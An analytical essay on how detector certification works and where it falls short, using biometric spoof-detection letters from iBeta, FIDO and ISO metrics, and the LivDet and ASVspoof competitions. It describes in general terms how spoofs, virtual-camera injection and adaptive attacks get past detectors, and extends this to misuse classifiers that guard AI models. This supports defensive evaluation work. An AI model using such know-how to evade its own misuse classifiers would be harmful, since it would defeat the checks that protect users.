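# Certifying detectors against a fixed set of attacks when attackers use improving generative models

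## What a detector certificate claims

A detector separates genuine inputs from forged or harmful ones. For example, it might distinguish a live face from a photograph, a real recording from a synthetic one, or an ordinary request to an AI model from a request for help with a crime. Buyers and regulators can rarely evaluate a detector themselves, so many rely on a laboratory that tests it against a list of attacks and reports how many the detector missed. The list contains attacks that existed when the laboratory wrote it, but attackers have generative models, which learn from examples to produce new images, video, speech or text and keep improving after the test.

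A typical certificate is the letter that iBeta Quality Assurance, a testing laboratory in Colorado, issued on 25 July 2025. Over ten days that month, iBeta (2025) presented fake faces to the iBar 600E, a device from the biometrics company Iris ID, running version 2.4.2 of the company's FacePAD software. The people whose faces the testers copied cooperated fully and supplied high-quality photos and videos. Testers alternated one genuine presentation with three fakes. They aimed for 150 attacks with each type of fake and allowed eight hours per type. The device classified each presentation as "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided", and an attack succeeded only if the result was "Live". None of the 900 attacks succeeded. iBeta found that the product complied with Level 1, the lowest of three levels at which it tests against an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard.

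The document that people in the trade call a "certificate" is, strictly, a letter of conformance. iBeta explains in *PAD Testing* (2022) that ISO sets no limit that would amount to "certification", and that the US accreditation authorities forbid laboratories and vendors to claim certification.

Suppose somebody invents a new way to fake a face in August 2025. How much evidence the 900 failures from July provide about it depends on how detectors make mistakes and on which of several claims a reader takes from the letter.

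### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors reduce an input to a single number, a score for how suspicious it looks, and compare that number with a threshold. If s(x) is the score of input x and t is the threshold, the detector rejects x when s(x) ≥ t and accepts it otherwise. It can go wrong by accepting an attack or by rejecting a genuine user. In ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard behind the iBeta letter, ISO (2023) gives each error its own rate:

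- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine, or P(s(x) < t) for attacks of that type.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks, or P(s(x) ≥ t) for genuine users.

Lowering t catches more attacks but turns away more genuine users, and raising it does the reverse. A device that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%. The 0% APCER in the July letter should therefore be read alongside the BPCER, which iBeta calculated but left to a final report. Buyers can also check iBeta's (2021) table of tested products, which includes the BPCER limits for its tests.

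Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold t, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of genuine inputs wrongly rejected as t varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in use, because it runs at a single threshold. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on deepfakes (AI-made videos that alter or borrow a person's likeness) from generators outside its training data. The detector had an AUROC of 0.902 but caught only 64.2% of the fakes.

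The attacks in the July letter were presentation attacks. ISO uses the term for anything a person presents to the capture device, such as a camera or fingerprint reader, to interfere with the biometric system. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the automatic detection of such attempts. ISO sorts the fakes into species, each with a common production method, which testers often call a recipe. Fake fingerprints of the same material and workmanship belong to one species even if their ridge patterns differ.

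A tester can also choose between fixed and adaptive attacks. The tester chooses a fixed attack set beforehand and does not revise it in response to the detector. iBeta's practice is close to this. It decides which species are relevant in a review before testing starts, and clients cannot choose them, so a vendor cannot pick easy attacks. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific detector being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's AI models from instructions hidden in material they read, says that non-adaptive tests are useful for establishing a baseline but often miss what a resourceful adversary would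 do next.

All of these terms also apply to misuse classifiers, which are models that screen an AI system's inputs or outputs and block those that would help someone cause harm. A misuse classifier can make two errors: letting a harmful exchange through or blocking a harmless one.

### Four claims in one result

Readers of a letter like iBeta's can take at least four different claims from it, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

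The claim **"these attacks failed"** describes a past test, so it will stay true of FacePAD 2.4.2 on an iBar 600E in July 2025 whatever attackers invent. It needs an honest count, a competent tester and a precise record of what the tester examined, and the July letter supports it well. The claim is also narrow, since iBeta tells buyers that conformance holds only for the version it tested and that newer or older versions may not conform. According to ISO, even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless.

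The claim "attacks of this kind fail" generalizes from the photographs and masks tested in the laboratory to all photographs and masks of the same species. Supporting it requires a sample that varies in the ways real attacks do. Two fakes made from one recipe can differ in success because of small accidents in production or because they copy different people. ISO notes that a different tester might achieve a higher or lower error rate, and that training in materials and presentation could raise it. Even with perfect sampling, zero successes do not show that the true success rate is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule of thumb for medical trials in which no harm occurred. By that rule, 150 failed attacks in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 3/150, or 2%, which would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

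**"Attackers with this budget fail."** Budget here means money, time and skill. ISO uses a broader term, attack potential, which also includes the attacker's knowledge and motivation. iBeta described the July attacks as "simple, readily available methods". For Level 1, its 2022 guide allows $30 of material per species and lists photographs, paper masks and short videos on a phone or laptop screen as typical examples. To support the claim, a tester would have to cover everything that an attacker with the same means might make, because the attacker can choose whichever species works best.

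ISO shows how much that freedom matters with an example of two systems that each face ten species. The first stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks overall. The second stops 85% of attacks from every species. The first has the better average, but ISO ranks it lower in a security analysis because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. The relevant quantity for a budget b is therefore the highest APCER among all the species that b can buy. A laboratory measures the highest APCER only among the species it tried, so, sampling error aside, its figure may be lower than the true maximum but cannot be higher.

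A test may cover only a small fraction of the possible attacks. For fingerprints alone, ISO estimates that tens of thousands of species could easily be defined using current materials. iBeta's July test covered six species, with 150 attacks for each, or 900 in total. ISO also warns in the standard's introduction that error rates for one set of fakes "cannot be assumed to be applicable to a different set".

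A claim about attackers with a larger budget requires a new test, and Iris ID paid for one. In a letter dated 30 December, iBeta (2025) reported on the same device at Level 2, with "mid-level methods", 24 hours for each type of fake, and five species. All 750 attacks failed. The software was by then FacePAD 2.5.3, so the two letters have no software version in common. What an attacker can do with a given budget also changes over time, even if the device stays the same. In 2022 iBeta listed 3D animation software among typical Level 2 methods, at up to $300 per species. If a free application comes to do the same work, a Level 1 attacker can afford the method, and an earlier Level 1 result no longer describes what such an attacker can do.

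To support the claim that **"the system is safe"**, the evidence must cover the detector, every way into the system, the other components, and what happens after an attack gets through. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes system-level security assessment (ISO, 2023). The iBeta test was narrower still. It tested liveness, which is whether the device can tell a living person from an artefact, and did not test whether the device can tell one person from another.

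Marketing can easily turn the narrowest claim into the widest. When Iris ID (2025) announced the July result that September, the company called it a "certification" and said that 900 failed attacks meant its algorithm and hardware "could not be fooled". The announcement also gave the level, the software version and the number of attacks, and linked to iBeta's letter, so a careful reader could work out what the laboratory had found. But a Level 1 pass does not establish that a system cannot be fooled, because if it did, the Level 2 test would be unnecessary.

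### How a true result goes out of date

Events after a test cannot undo the failures that the tester recorded, but the support those failures give the three wider claims can weaken in four ways.

- **A new attack species.** Someone finds a recipe that the laboratory did not try, and the claim about budget fails even if every species on the list is still harmless.
- **A new route of attack.** Someone leaves the camera alone and feeds forged data into the system behind it, for example through a virtual camera, where a test of presentation attacks has nothing to measure.
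- **A better generator.** The type of forgery keeps its name but loses the flaws on which the detector relied, as when the detector of Richings and colleagues went from catching 98.7% of deepfakes in one collection to 64.2% in a newer one.
- **An attacker who adapts.** Someone studies the particular detector, or simply watches which attempts it rejects, and revises the attack until it passes.

A generator that produces a new sort of face video might count as a new species of attack or as a better example of an old one, depending on how finely the tester defines the recipe. A list that reads only "video on a phone screen" would not reflect the change. The problem also arises outside biometrics. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that a defence is only as effective as its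 performance against both existing and unforeseen attacks. They add that new defences often look very powerful at first but soon prove weak against unforeseen types of attack.

### Why biometrics is a useful record

Misuse classifiers for AI models are new, but people have been attacking fingerprint readers with artificial fingers and publishing the results since 1998. That field has since built much of what AI safety certification would need.

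Certification standards are public and dated, so an outsider can see when the authorities recognised a threat. The version history in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, shows that deepfake video was added in August 2023 to the attacks that laboratories must test. Gail Audette of the testing company iBeta had expected such revisions. FIDO's standard fixed 10 of the 12 artefacts for its two attack levels, so Audette concluded in Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field* that FIDO would have to update it over time.

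The laboratories are also subject to outside oversight. A NIST programme accredits iBeta for this kind of test, and iBeta's letters describe the method, dates and software version in enough detail for others to see what it did and did not try.

The Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) has run every two years since 2009. Its organisers supply training images and then score each entry on new ones. In *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022) count seven editions up to 2021, over which the number of algorithms rose from 4 to 23. The first three editions used essentially the same materials for the fake fingerprints, and the organisers came to suspect that entrants were tuning their detectors to that fixed list. From 2015 they included unfamiliar materials in the test.

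Finally, the attackers are real and stand to make money. In *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) describe impostors who use deepfakes in video calls to get hired, and criticize common detector training sets for relying on outdated generators. iBeta designed its Level 3 test partly in response to fraud with AI-generated faces. "It just keeps escalating," iBeta's Evan Call said in a June 2025 interview, quoted in Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. iBeta signed the letter for FacePAD 2.4.2 a month later.

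## How a spoof-detection test turns a list of attacks into a pass

A laboratory follows a set procedure to reach a result like the one for FacePAD 2.4.2, and much of what the result can support depends on choices the laboratory makes before testing begins. The general rules come from ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 and still the one ISO lists as published. iBeta's letters are based on this standard, which leaves others to set the pass mark.

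FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) is the most useful public document for a protocol with specific numbers. Version 4.1, from January 2025, appears to be the latest, and FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* marks it as active.

### From a recipe to a verdict

The laboratory first chooses which species of attack to test, since it can try only a few. FIDO sorts attacks into three levels according to the time, skill and equipment they need, and how hard it is to obtain the victim's face, voice or fingerprint. A layman can mount a Level A attack within a day using ordinary equipment, for example by printing a photo from social media. A Level B attack, such as a paper mask, takes a proficient person up to a week and may require a video of the victim. Level C attacks, such as silicone masks and elaborate deepfakes, take an expert more than a week. The laboratory picks six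 species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C.

Fourteen species can be less varied than the number suggests, because FIDO counts even similar attacks as separate species, such as photographs from two makes of printer. Half of the Level B species must suit the technology of the particular product, so the laboratory needs access to the product to design them. For instance, a near-infrared camera responds to a printed photo differently from an ordinary camera, and FIDO mentions keeping only the red channel of the image as one way to prepare a photo for it. FIDO's Biometric Secretariat approves the selection of species.

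The laboratory then gives the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for all the species it has chosen, and FIDO requires it to do so "well in advance of testing". A vendor can use that time to make the same fakes and train its detector on them. This includes the tailored species, so the vendor knows in advance even the attacks designed for its product. Disclosure is reasonable in that the vendor knows what its product will be tested against, and a vendor that prepares properly will at least sell a product that stops the listed attacks. But it also changes what a pass means, because a detector that has learned the sheen of one brand of photo paper may do as well in the test as one that can recognise skin. Testers could tell the two apart only by using a fake from outside the list.

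Next the testers make the fakes. They recruit 15 people, enrol them in the system, and make one instrument per person for each species, for a total of 210. They must check each instrument before using it, because a badly made fake would fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the detector. For example, FIDO suggests presenting the fake to a different biometric system that has no spoof detection. If that system recognises the person, the fake is a good enough likeness to be worth testing.

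The testers present each instrument ten times, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 overall. A transaction may include several attempts, and it ends when the system accepts or rejects. The vendor sets the decision threshold, which must stay the same throughout, including when the laboratory measures how often the system rejects genuine users. This prevents the vendor from using a stricter threshold for the attacks than for genuine users.

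If the system fails to capture a usable sample from a fake, FIDO counts the transaction but not an error, because some systems respond to a suspected attack this way. If a product does not react to the first three instruments of some material, the testers may skip the rest and record a rate of 0%. Finally, the testers compare the rate for each species with the limit.

iBeta follows a similar outline with its own numbers. Borgstrom (2026), in *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter*, describes a run from that August on a liveness check that works through a phone's web browser. With 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations to fit into eight hours for each species, the testers had an average of 2.4 minutes per presentation, including any time they spent adjusting the angle or the light.

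### The four rates

Four rates determine whether a detector passes. APCER and BPCER are already familiar, and the other two are defined below, where APCER(k) is the APCER of species k.

- APCER at attack potential A = the largest APCER(k) among the species that an attacker with potential A could use
- IAPAR(k) = (attacks of species k that the whole system accepts as the victim) ÷ (all attacks of species k)

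IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the only one of the four metrics that involves the victim's identity. A complete face-recognition system has a spoof detector, which checks whether a living person is present, and a matcher, which checks whether it is the right person. An impostor has to get past both. The Swiss research institute Idiap, for example, combined the two components' scores to calculate the IAPAR in its *Attestation Letter* (2025).

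If M(k) is the share of fakes getting past the detector that also match the victim, then IAPAR(k) = APCER(k) × M(k). IAPAR therefore cannot exceed APCER for the same attacks, and a detector that accepts many fakes can still have a low IAPAR if few of them match the victim. Suppose a detector accepts 20% of one kind of mask as alive, but only 30% of those look enough like the victim to match. The IAPAR is 6%, which is below FIDO's stricter limit of 7%. An attacker with a better likeness could raise the success rate to 20% without getting any more masks past the liveness check. FIDO's quality check partly guards against this by removing fakes that no matcher would recognise.

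Vendors like to quote a single number for a detector's performance. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, a set of slides by the convenor of the responsible ISO working group, recommends reporting the BPCER at a fixed APCER. "BPCER20", for instance, is the share of genuine users the detector rejects when its threshold lets through 5%, or one in 20, of the attacks from the most successful species. Busch advises against the half-total error rate, which is the average of the two error rates. From a half-total error rate of 5%, a buyer couldn't tell whether the detector stops every attack but rejects 10% of genuine users, or accepts every genuine user but also 10% of the attacks.

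The 2023 edition of the ISO standard also introduced RIAPAR, a combined figure for complete systems. It is the sum, at a single threshold, of the IAPAR and the false reject rate (the share of genuine users the whole system rejects), so a system cannot get a good RIAPAR by rejecting everybody.

### iBeta's levels and FIDO's limits

iBeta's three levels differ mainly in how much time and money the testers may spend. The 2022 guide by iBeta sets out the first two, and they have hardly moved since. As late as March 2026, Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2* described Level 2 in the same terms.

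Level 3, which iBeta announced for face recognition, is newer. *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored Biometric Update article from June 2025, contains interviews with its designers. They had bought custom-made, hyper-realistic masks from around the world and hired artists to make pieces that imitate the movements some liveness checks request. They also planned to adjust the lighting and surroundings for each product. David Yambay, iBeta's deputy director of biometrics, said the tester would have a lot of time to think about each attempt.

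The first pass came seven months later. Borgstrom (2026), in *Yoti PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter*, reports that testers attacked a liveness check from the identity company Yoti between 30 December 2025 and 23 January 2026. They had 56 hours for each of three species, or about 17 minutes per presentation, and none of their 450 attacks succeeded. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti’s passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3*, also a sponsored article, a product must stop at least 95% of the attacks from every species to pass. The article gives the number of attempts as up to 20 per species, but the letter gives 150. With 150 attempts, a product could pass with up to seven successful attacks per species.

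| Test | Limits on the attacker | Species | Attacks per species | Successes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 8 hours and $30 per species | 6 | 150 | None |
| iBeta Level 2 | 24 hours and $300 per species | 5 | 150 | 1% |
| iBeta Level 3 | 56 hours per species; masks can cost thousands of dollars | 3 | 150 | 5% of each species |
| FIDO Alliance, version 4.1 | Up to a day (Level A) or a week (Level B) | 14 | 150 | 7% or 15% of each species |

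The iBeta figures, including the limit of zero successes, apply to liveness checks alone, whereas FIDO's 7% limit on IAPAR applies to the whole system, so the last column can't be read as a ranking.

The number of species tested falls as the iBeta level rises. A Level 3 tester works much harder on each fake but tries half as many species as a Level 1 tester, so a Level 3 pass cannot replace passes at the lower levels. iBeta requires a product to complete Level 1 before attempting Level 2, but the detector may change between tests. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, told Biometric Update that the company had begun to redesign its liveness detection 18 months earlier and would retire the model that had passed Levels 1 and 2. Unless Yoti also put the new model through the lower levels, its passes were earned by different detectors.

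iBeta also does not specify whether the 1% allowance at Level 2 applies to each species or to the whole test. If it applies to all 750 attacks, a product could pass with seven successful attacks, all from one species. The APCER for that species would be 4.7%, and an attacker would use that species.

FIDO avoids that ambiguity by applying its limit to each species separately. To meet the 7% limit, a product may let through at most 10 of 150 attacks from any species. To meet the 15% limit, which earns a lower grade, it may let through at most 22. A FIDO draft from January 2018 was less strict, requiring an IAPAR below 20% for only five of the six Level A species and three of the four Level B species. Attacks from the remaining species at each level could succeed almost half the time. FIDO adopted the 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% grade a year later.

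For products that verify people's identity remotely by comparing a selfie with an identity document, FIDO also limits successful attacks to 4% across all species together, or 84 in 2,100. The per-species limit alone would permit 140. The overall limit therefore prevents a product from passing if it is just under the per-species limit for every species.

### What 150 failures show

The rule of thumb that allows a true success rate of up to 2% after 150 failed attacks has a short derivation. Suppose that a species has a true success rate p and that attempts are independent. The probability that all 150 attacks fail is (1 − p)^150. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest value of p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

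p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 1.98%

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Limits on retries help less than one might expect. The FIDO Alliance requires remote identity checks to stop after five transactions. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, five attempts give an attacker about a 10% chance against one victim. An attacker who will accept any account can make five attempts on each of 20 accounts, which gives an 87% chance of at least one success.

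Tests of complete systems tend to be smaller and less conclusive. In a Level 2 test of a face-recognition product, iBeta (2024) made 60 attacks with each species of attack on each of two phones. None succeeded, but 60 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%.

The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but in practice they come in clusters. FIDO's 150 transactions per species use only 15 instruments, each presented ten times, and repeated presentations of the same mask will probably give the same result. If the result depended entirely on the instrument, the test would amount to 15 trials, and 15 failed attacks leave an upper bound of 18%. iBeta's guide lists ten subjects for its liveness tests. If the result depended entirely on whose face the testers had copied, ten failed attacks would leave a bound of 26%. The appropriate bound presumably lies between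 these figures and 2%, but a reader can't tell where from a letter that reports only the total number of attacks. ISO notes that the uncertainty for a species depends on the number of artefacts and the number of individuals.

Clustering also affects the attacker's chances. A criminal gains little from trying a single bad mask 100 times, so the 87% would be too high. But someone who makes 20 masks and finds one that works can keep using it.

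FIDO's limits allow some attacks to succeed, which raises a slightly different problem. Ten successes in 150 attacks is a measured rate of 6.7%, but on the same assumption of independence, the true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. For 22 successes, the bound is about 20%. When FIDO measures how often a system confuses two people or rejects the right one, it requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to fall below the limit. For attacks, it compares the raw rate with the limit and applies no such margin. Under the 80% rule, the 7% limit would allow only seven successes per species.

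FIDO responds that vendors build in their own margin because they know that results vary between tests. A product that is mediocre across the board would need one. With a true IAPAR of exactly 7% for every species, it would pass the test for any one species about half the time, but for all 14 only about once in 10,000 tests. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of around 3%. But a product with one weak spot has a better chance of passing without that margin. If it were nearly perfect against 13 species and let through 10% of attacks from the fourteenth, it would still pass roughly one time in nine.

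Retries make it more likely that a flawed product will pass. According to Biometric Update, iBeta lets a company try again twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing the test itself. Consider a product that stops every Level 1 attack except for 1% of those from one species. It has a 22% chance of stopping all 150 attacks from that species, and a 39% chance if it can take the test twice. These figures assume that the vendor changes nothing between attempts, although retries are meant to let it fix the fault. A reader of the final letter cannot tell whether the product passed on its first or second attempt. iBeta's public list, *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, contains results that vendors have agreed in writing to publish.

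According to the same page, iBeta has tightened its limit on BPCER. A vendor working under the older limit could set a stricter threshold to catch the fakes, even if it turned away more genuine users. A letter with an APCER of 0% may therefore have been easier to earn under the older limit than under the new one, even at the same level.

### Why 900 attacks are not better than 150

iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) reports one APCER of 0% for all 900 attacks, and the December letter for Level 2, iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026), does the same for 750. Strictly, ISO defines APCER for one species at a time. The difference does no harm when every count is zero, since a total of zero means zero for each species. But it invites a calculation that is wrong. Three divided by 900 is 0.33%, and a reader might conclude that an attacker has at most one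 chance in 300.

The 0.33% figure bounds the average success rate across six species used in equal proportions, but attackers can use them in any proportion. Suppose a device stops every attack from five species and lets through 2% of attacks from the sixth. Its average rate is 0.33%, but an attacker who has the sixth recipe can succeed 2% of the time. The device always stops the 750 attacks from the first five species, so the chance of seeing no success in 900 attacks is the chance of seeing none in the 150 from the sixth, about 5%. This device is therefore at the edge of what the larger test can rule out.

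Testing six species is still better than testing one because it widens the range of attacks that the bound covers. The 2% bound holds for the worst of the six, without a correction for multiple comparisons, because a weakness in any of them would have had 150 chances to appear. Only more attacks within a species can tighten the bound. To lower it to 0.33% for each of the six, a laboratory would need 900 attacks per species, or 5,400 in total, with enough different masks and faces that the attacks aren't near copies of one another.

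An average would hide the same kind of weakness in ISO's example of two systems. One species in ten always defeats System 1 and the other nine never do, while System 2 stops 85% of attacks from every species. Someone who tries each species in turn against System 1 will find the one that works within ten attempts and can then get in every time. Against System 2, ten attempts produce at least one success about 80% of the time, but the next attempt is still only 15% likely to work. A 15% limit on the success rate of each species would pass System 2 and fail System 1, whereas a 15% limit on the overall rate would pass both. If the laboratory had left out the tenth species, System 1 would have had a perfect score. ISO adds that System 1 is the better of the two if something prevents attackers from using that species. An office might have a guard at the door who would notice a silicone mask, but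 a bank has nobody watching when a customer opens an account from home.

### Why another laboratory may get another number

ISO acknowledges that an error rate for spoof detection is a poor guide to how a detector will handle fakes outside the test. In ordinary biometric testing, which measures how often a system confuses two people, a laboratory can recruit a representative group of users and expect much the same rates from a different group. ISO says it may be impossible to find a representative set of species, or types, of fake, because any material that can hold a fingerprint pattern is a candidate, and small changes in age, thickness, moisture or temperature can alter the result. A proper statistical analysis of the fingerprint recipes available today would take hundreds of thousands of presentations. Testing 10,000 species at eight hours each would take one tester about 40 working years.

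Two laboratories that test the same product may also get different results. ISO warns that error rates are "not necessarily reproducible by different test laboratories", since they depend on the application, the test approach and the tester's skill as well as on the product. A practised tester learns how hard to press a gelatin finger or how to tilt a screen to avoid glare. FIDO reasonably tries to make its laboratories more consistent by vetting the species and requiring checks on every fake, but these measures cannot standardise how testers handle the fakes.

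This variation matters more for a good result than for a bad one. A $30 paper mask that gets through reveals a real weakness even if another tester would have missed it, but if no mask gets through, the detector may be strong or the tester may not have thought of the right attack. ISO therefore treats any success rate above zero only as proof that the instrument can succeed, not as an estimate of how often it will succeed for others.

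### The case for testing against a list

The test is still useful even if it can't prove that a detector is strong, because many products are weak and it is better at exposing those. One successful attack is enough to fail Level 1, so a vendor whose detector accepts a printed photograph will learn of the flaw in the laboratory before its customers do. At the higher levels, the prospect of a test seems to have changed what companies build. Tombs told Biometric Update that Yoti could not be sure of reaching Level 3 by extending its existing approach, so its researchers looked for a new way to detect the hardest masks. He was describing his own product in an article his company paid for, but he would have had little reason to admit the older model's limits unless they were real.

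The levels also appear to separate products. By Tombs's count, 108 companies had passed Level 1 by January 2026 and 66 had passed Level 2, though some of the difference must come from companies that never attempted the second test. When Yoti became the first to pass Level 3, iBeta's Evan Call said in a release quoted by Biometric Update that several others were still trying. Some have since passed. Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test* reports a pass after 900 attacks, 450 on each of two devices. In May 2026 the London company Shufti announced an APCER and a BPCER of 0% on both iOS and Android, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors*. As more products reach zero errors, the test will do less to distinguish the best from the adequate, though it will still keep out the worst as long as buyers require it.

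The test can also set a minimum detection rate for a product that passes. ISO suggests that, without a model of how skilled attackers are, a security evaluation should assume the worst and use the best possible fakes. The result is then a "guaranteed minimal detection rate for the specific test set". The guarantee is subject to the sampling error described above, and it depends on the laboratory making fakes at least as well as criminals do. iBeta's testers have an advantage because they copy the faces of willing subjects. An attacker who follows one of the same recipes with a picture from the victim's social media account will usually have less material to copy from.

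## Attack types that were not on the list

A test result covers only the fakes the laboratory tried. A detector's performance on other fakes depends on which features it uses to recognise the listed ones, and most detectors learn those features from examples.

### What a detector learns from known fakes

Engineers train a typical detector on thousands of labelled images of genuine users and fakes. The detector learns whatever differences separate the two groups in those images, whether or not they relate to being alive. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signs of a fake face: paper texture, the moiré pattern that a screen can leave in a picture, and the absence of natural depth and reflection. A silicone mask has depth but no paper texture or moiré, so a detector that relies on those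 cues has little basis for rejecting it.

Fingerprints offer a similar choice of cues. In their review of the LivDet competition from 2009 to 2015, Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues describe an early method that used two of them. Live fingers sweat, which makes the ridges of the print look patchy, and fake fingers leave grainy specks in the valleys between the ridges. The specks depend on the material, so a forger who finds a smoother one gets rid of them but still has to imitate sweat.

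If this account is right, detectors should catch a new type of fake only when it shares flaws with the old ones. Competitions in detecting fake fingerprints and fake speech have tested this by withholding some attack types from entrants.

### Fingerprints made of unfamiliar materials

From 2017 the LivDet organisers tested only with materials absent from the training images. Micheletto and colleagues give the average error rates of the three best algorithms in each edition:

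| Edition | Test materials | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine prints rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Familiar | 26.97% | 23.52% |
| 2013 | Familiar | 21.55% | 6.26% |
| 2015 | Some new | 6.89% | 5.94% |
| 2017 | All new | 4.97% | 4.99% |
| 2019 | All new | 4.75% | 4.15% |
| 2021 | All new | 27.02% | 1.10% |

In the 2017 and 2019 competitions, the best detectors accepted fewer than one in 20 fakes made of materials they had not been trained on. The best detectors in 2011 had accepted more than a quarter of fakes, even though those fakes were made of materials they had been trained on. Much of the improvement probably came from deep learning, which a winning entry first used in 2015.

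In 2021 the acceptance rate for fakes rose more than fivefold. One reason was ScreenSpoof, a new method in which the forger photographs a fingerprint left on a phone screen, cleans up the picture and makes a mould from it. The victim need not cooperate or even know. But the three best algorithms also accepted 17.13% of the fakes that the organisers moulded from willing volunteers in the usual way.

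Micheletto and colleagues attribute much of that to the training images. The 2021 training set was the only one without glue-like material, and the two hardest test materials were Elmer's glue and a glue-like mixture called Mix 1. The organisers had used Mix 1 in 2019 too, when the training set included wood glue, and detectors handled it far better then. The comparison is imperfect because the entrants also changed between editions. The 2021 algorithms rejected very few genuine prints, so some of the extra fakes may have got through because the detectors were more lenient overall.

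The error rates for individual materials also changed for other reasons. Liquid Ecoflex, a silicone rubber, was very easy to detect in 2017 but about average in 2019, although the training set was the same. In 2017, a novice had made some of the test fakes, and some of the people in the test also appeared in the training images, both of which probably made detection easier.

A new method of making fakes may also be less effective than the old ones. In 2013 the organisers lifted fingerprints from surfaces, much as a forensic examiner would, and made fakes from the traces, losing many details in the process. On one scanner the entrants' average error was 7.32%, compared with 31.30% in 2011 for fakes moulded directly from fingers.

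LivDet also tests complete fingerprint readers. In 2015 an anonymous company's reader accepted 11.09% of fakes made from recipes the company knew about but only 1% of those made from recipes it didn't. Play-Doh, which was on the list, caused the higher rate. The organisers tried six colours and found that the reader reliably caught yellow and white but behaved differently with others. A laboratory that had tested only yellow Play-Doh would have reported a strong result for Play-Doh in general.

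### Synthetic speech and the one method that got through

Speech researchers ran a similar experiment in 2015 with the first ASVspoof challenge, a competition to tell genuine voices from artificial ones. Entrants trained their detectors on five methods of faking a voice, and the organisers tested them on those five and five new ones. The organisers ranked entries by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

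The winning entry's error rate averaged 0.41% on the known methods and 2.01% on the new ones. Nearly all of the difference came from a single new method, S10, on which the error rate was 8.49%. On the other four new methods it averaged 0.39%, no worse than on the methods the entry had trained on.

The way the methods work explains the pattern. Nine of the ten used a vocoder, a program that rebuilds a sound wave from a compact description of the voice, and vocoders leave traces. S10 joined short pieces of real recorded speech and needed no vocoder. The four other new methods did use one, so they differed little from the known methods for a detector that relied on vocoder traces.

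ASVspoof 5, whose results came out in 2024, was a much harder test. None of the attacks in the final evaluation appeared in the training data, and for the first time the organisers included adversarial attacks, which process a fake voice with filters tuned to fool a detector or a speaker-recognition system. The two detectors that the organisers supplied for comparison had equal error rates of about 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the competition's data reached 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.6%. The organisers also used many more speakers, more varied recording conditions and several kinds of audio compression, so the adversarial attacks account for only part of the difficulty.

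### Face detectors on somebody else's data

In *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection*, Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues (2025) used five collections of images that included printed photos, replayed videos, 3D masks and silicone masks. They trained four neural networks on one collection at a time. The networks were about 99% accurate on new images from the same collection, but averaged 52% on the other collections, where guessing would have scored 50% because about half the images were fakes. One network trained on 3D masks was right only 34.8% of the time about printed photos and replays, so what it had learned from the masks made it worse than guessing. The four designs did not differ significantly, which suggests that the weakness lay in the training data.

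Kuznetsov and colleagues then trained the networks on all five collections together. The best one reached an average accuracy of 99.9% on test images from the same five collections, whose cameras and types of fake were already in its training data. The researchers present this as solving the problem of generalization, but it shows only that a network can learn to detect a longer list of fakes. To measure how well it detects unlisted fakes, they would have had to test it on a collection left out of training.

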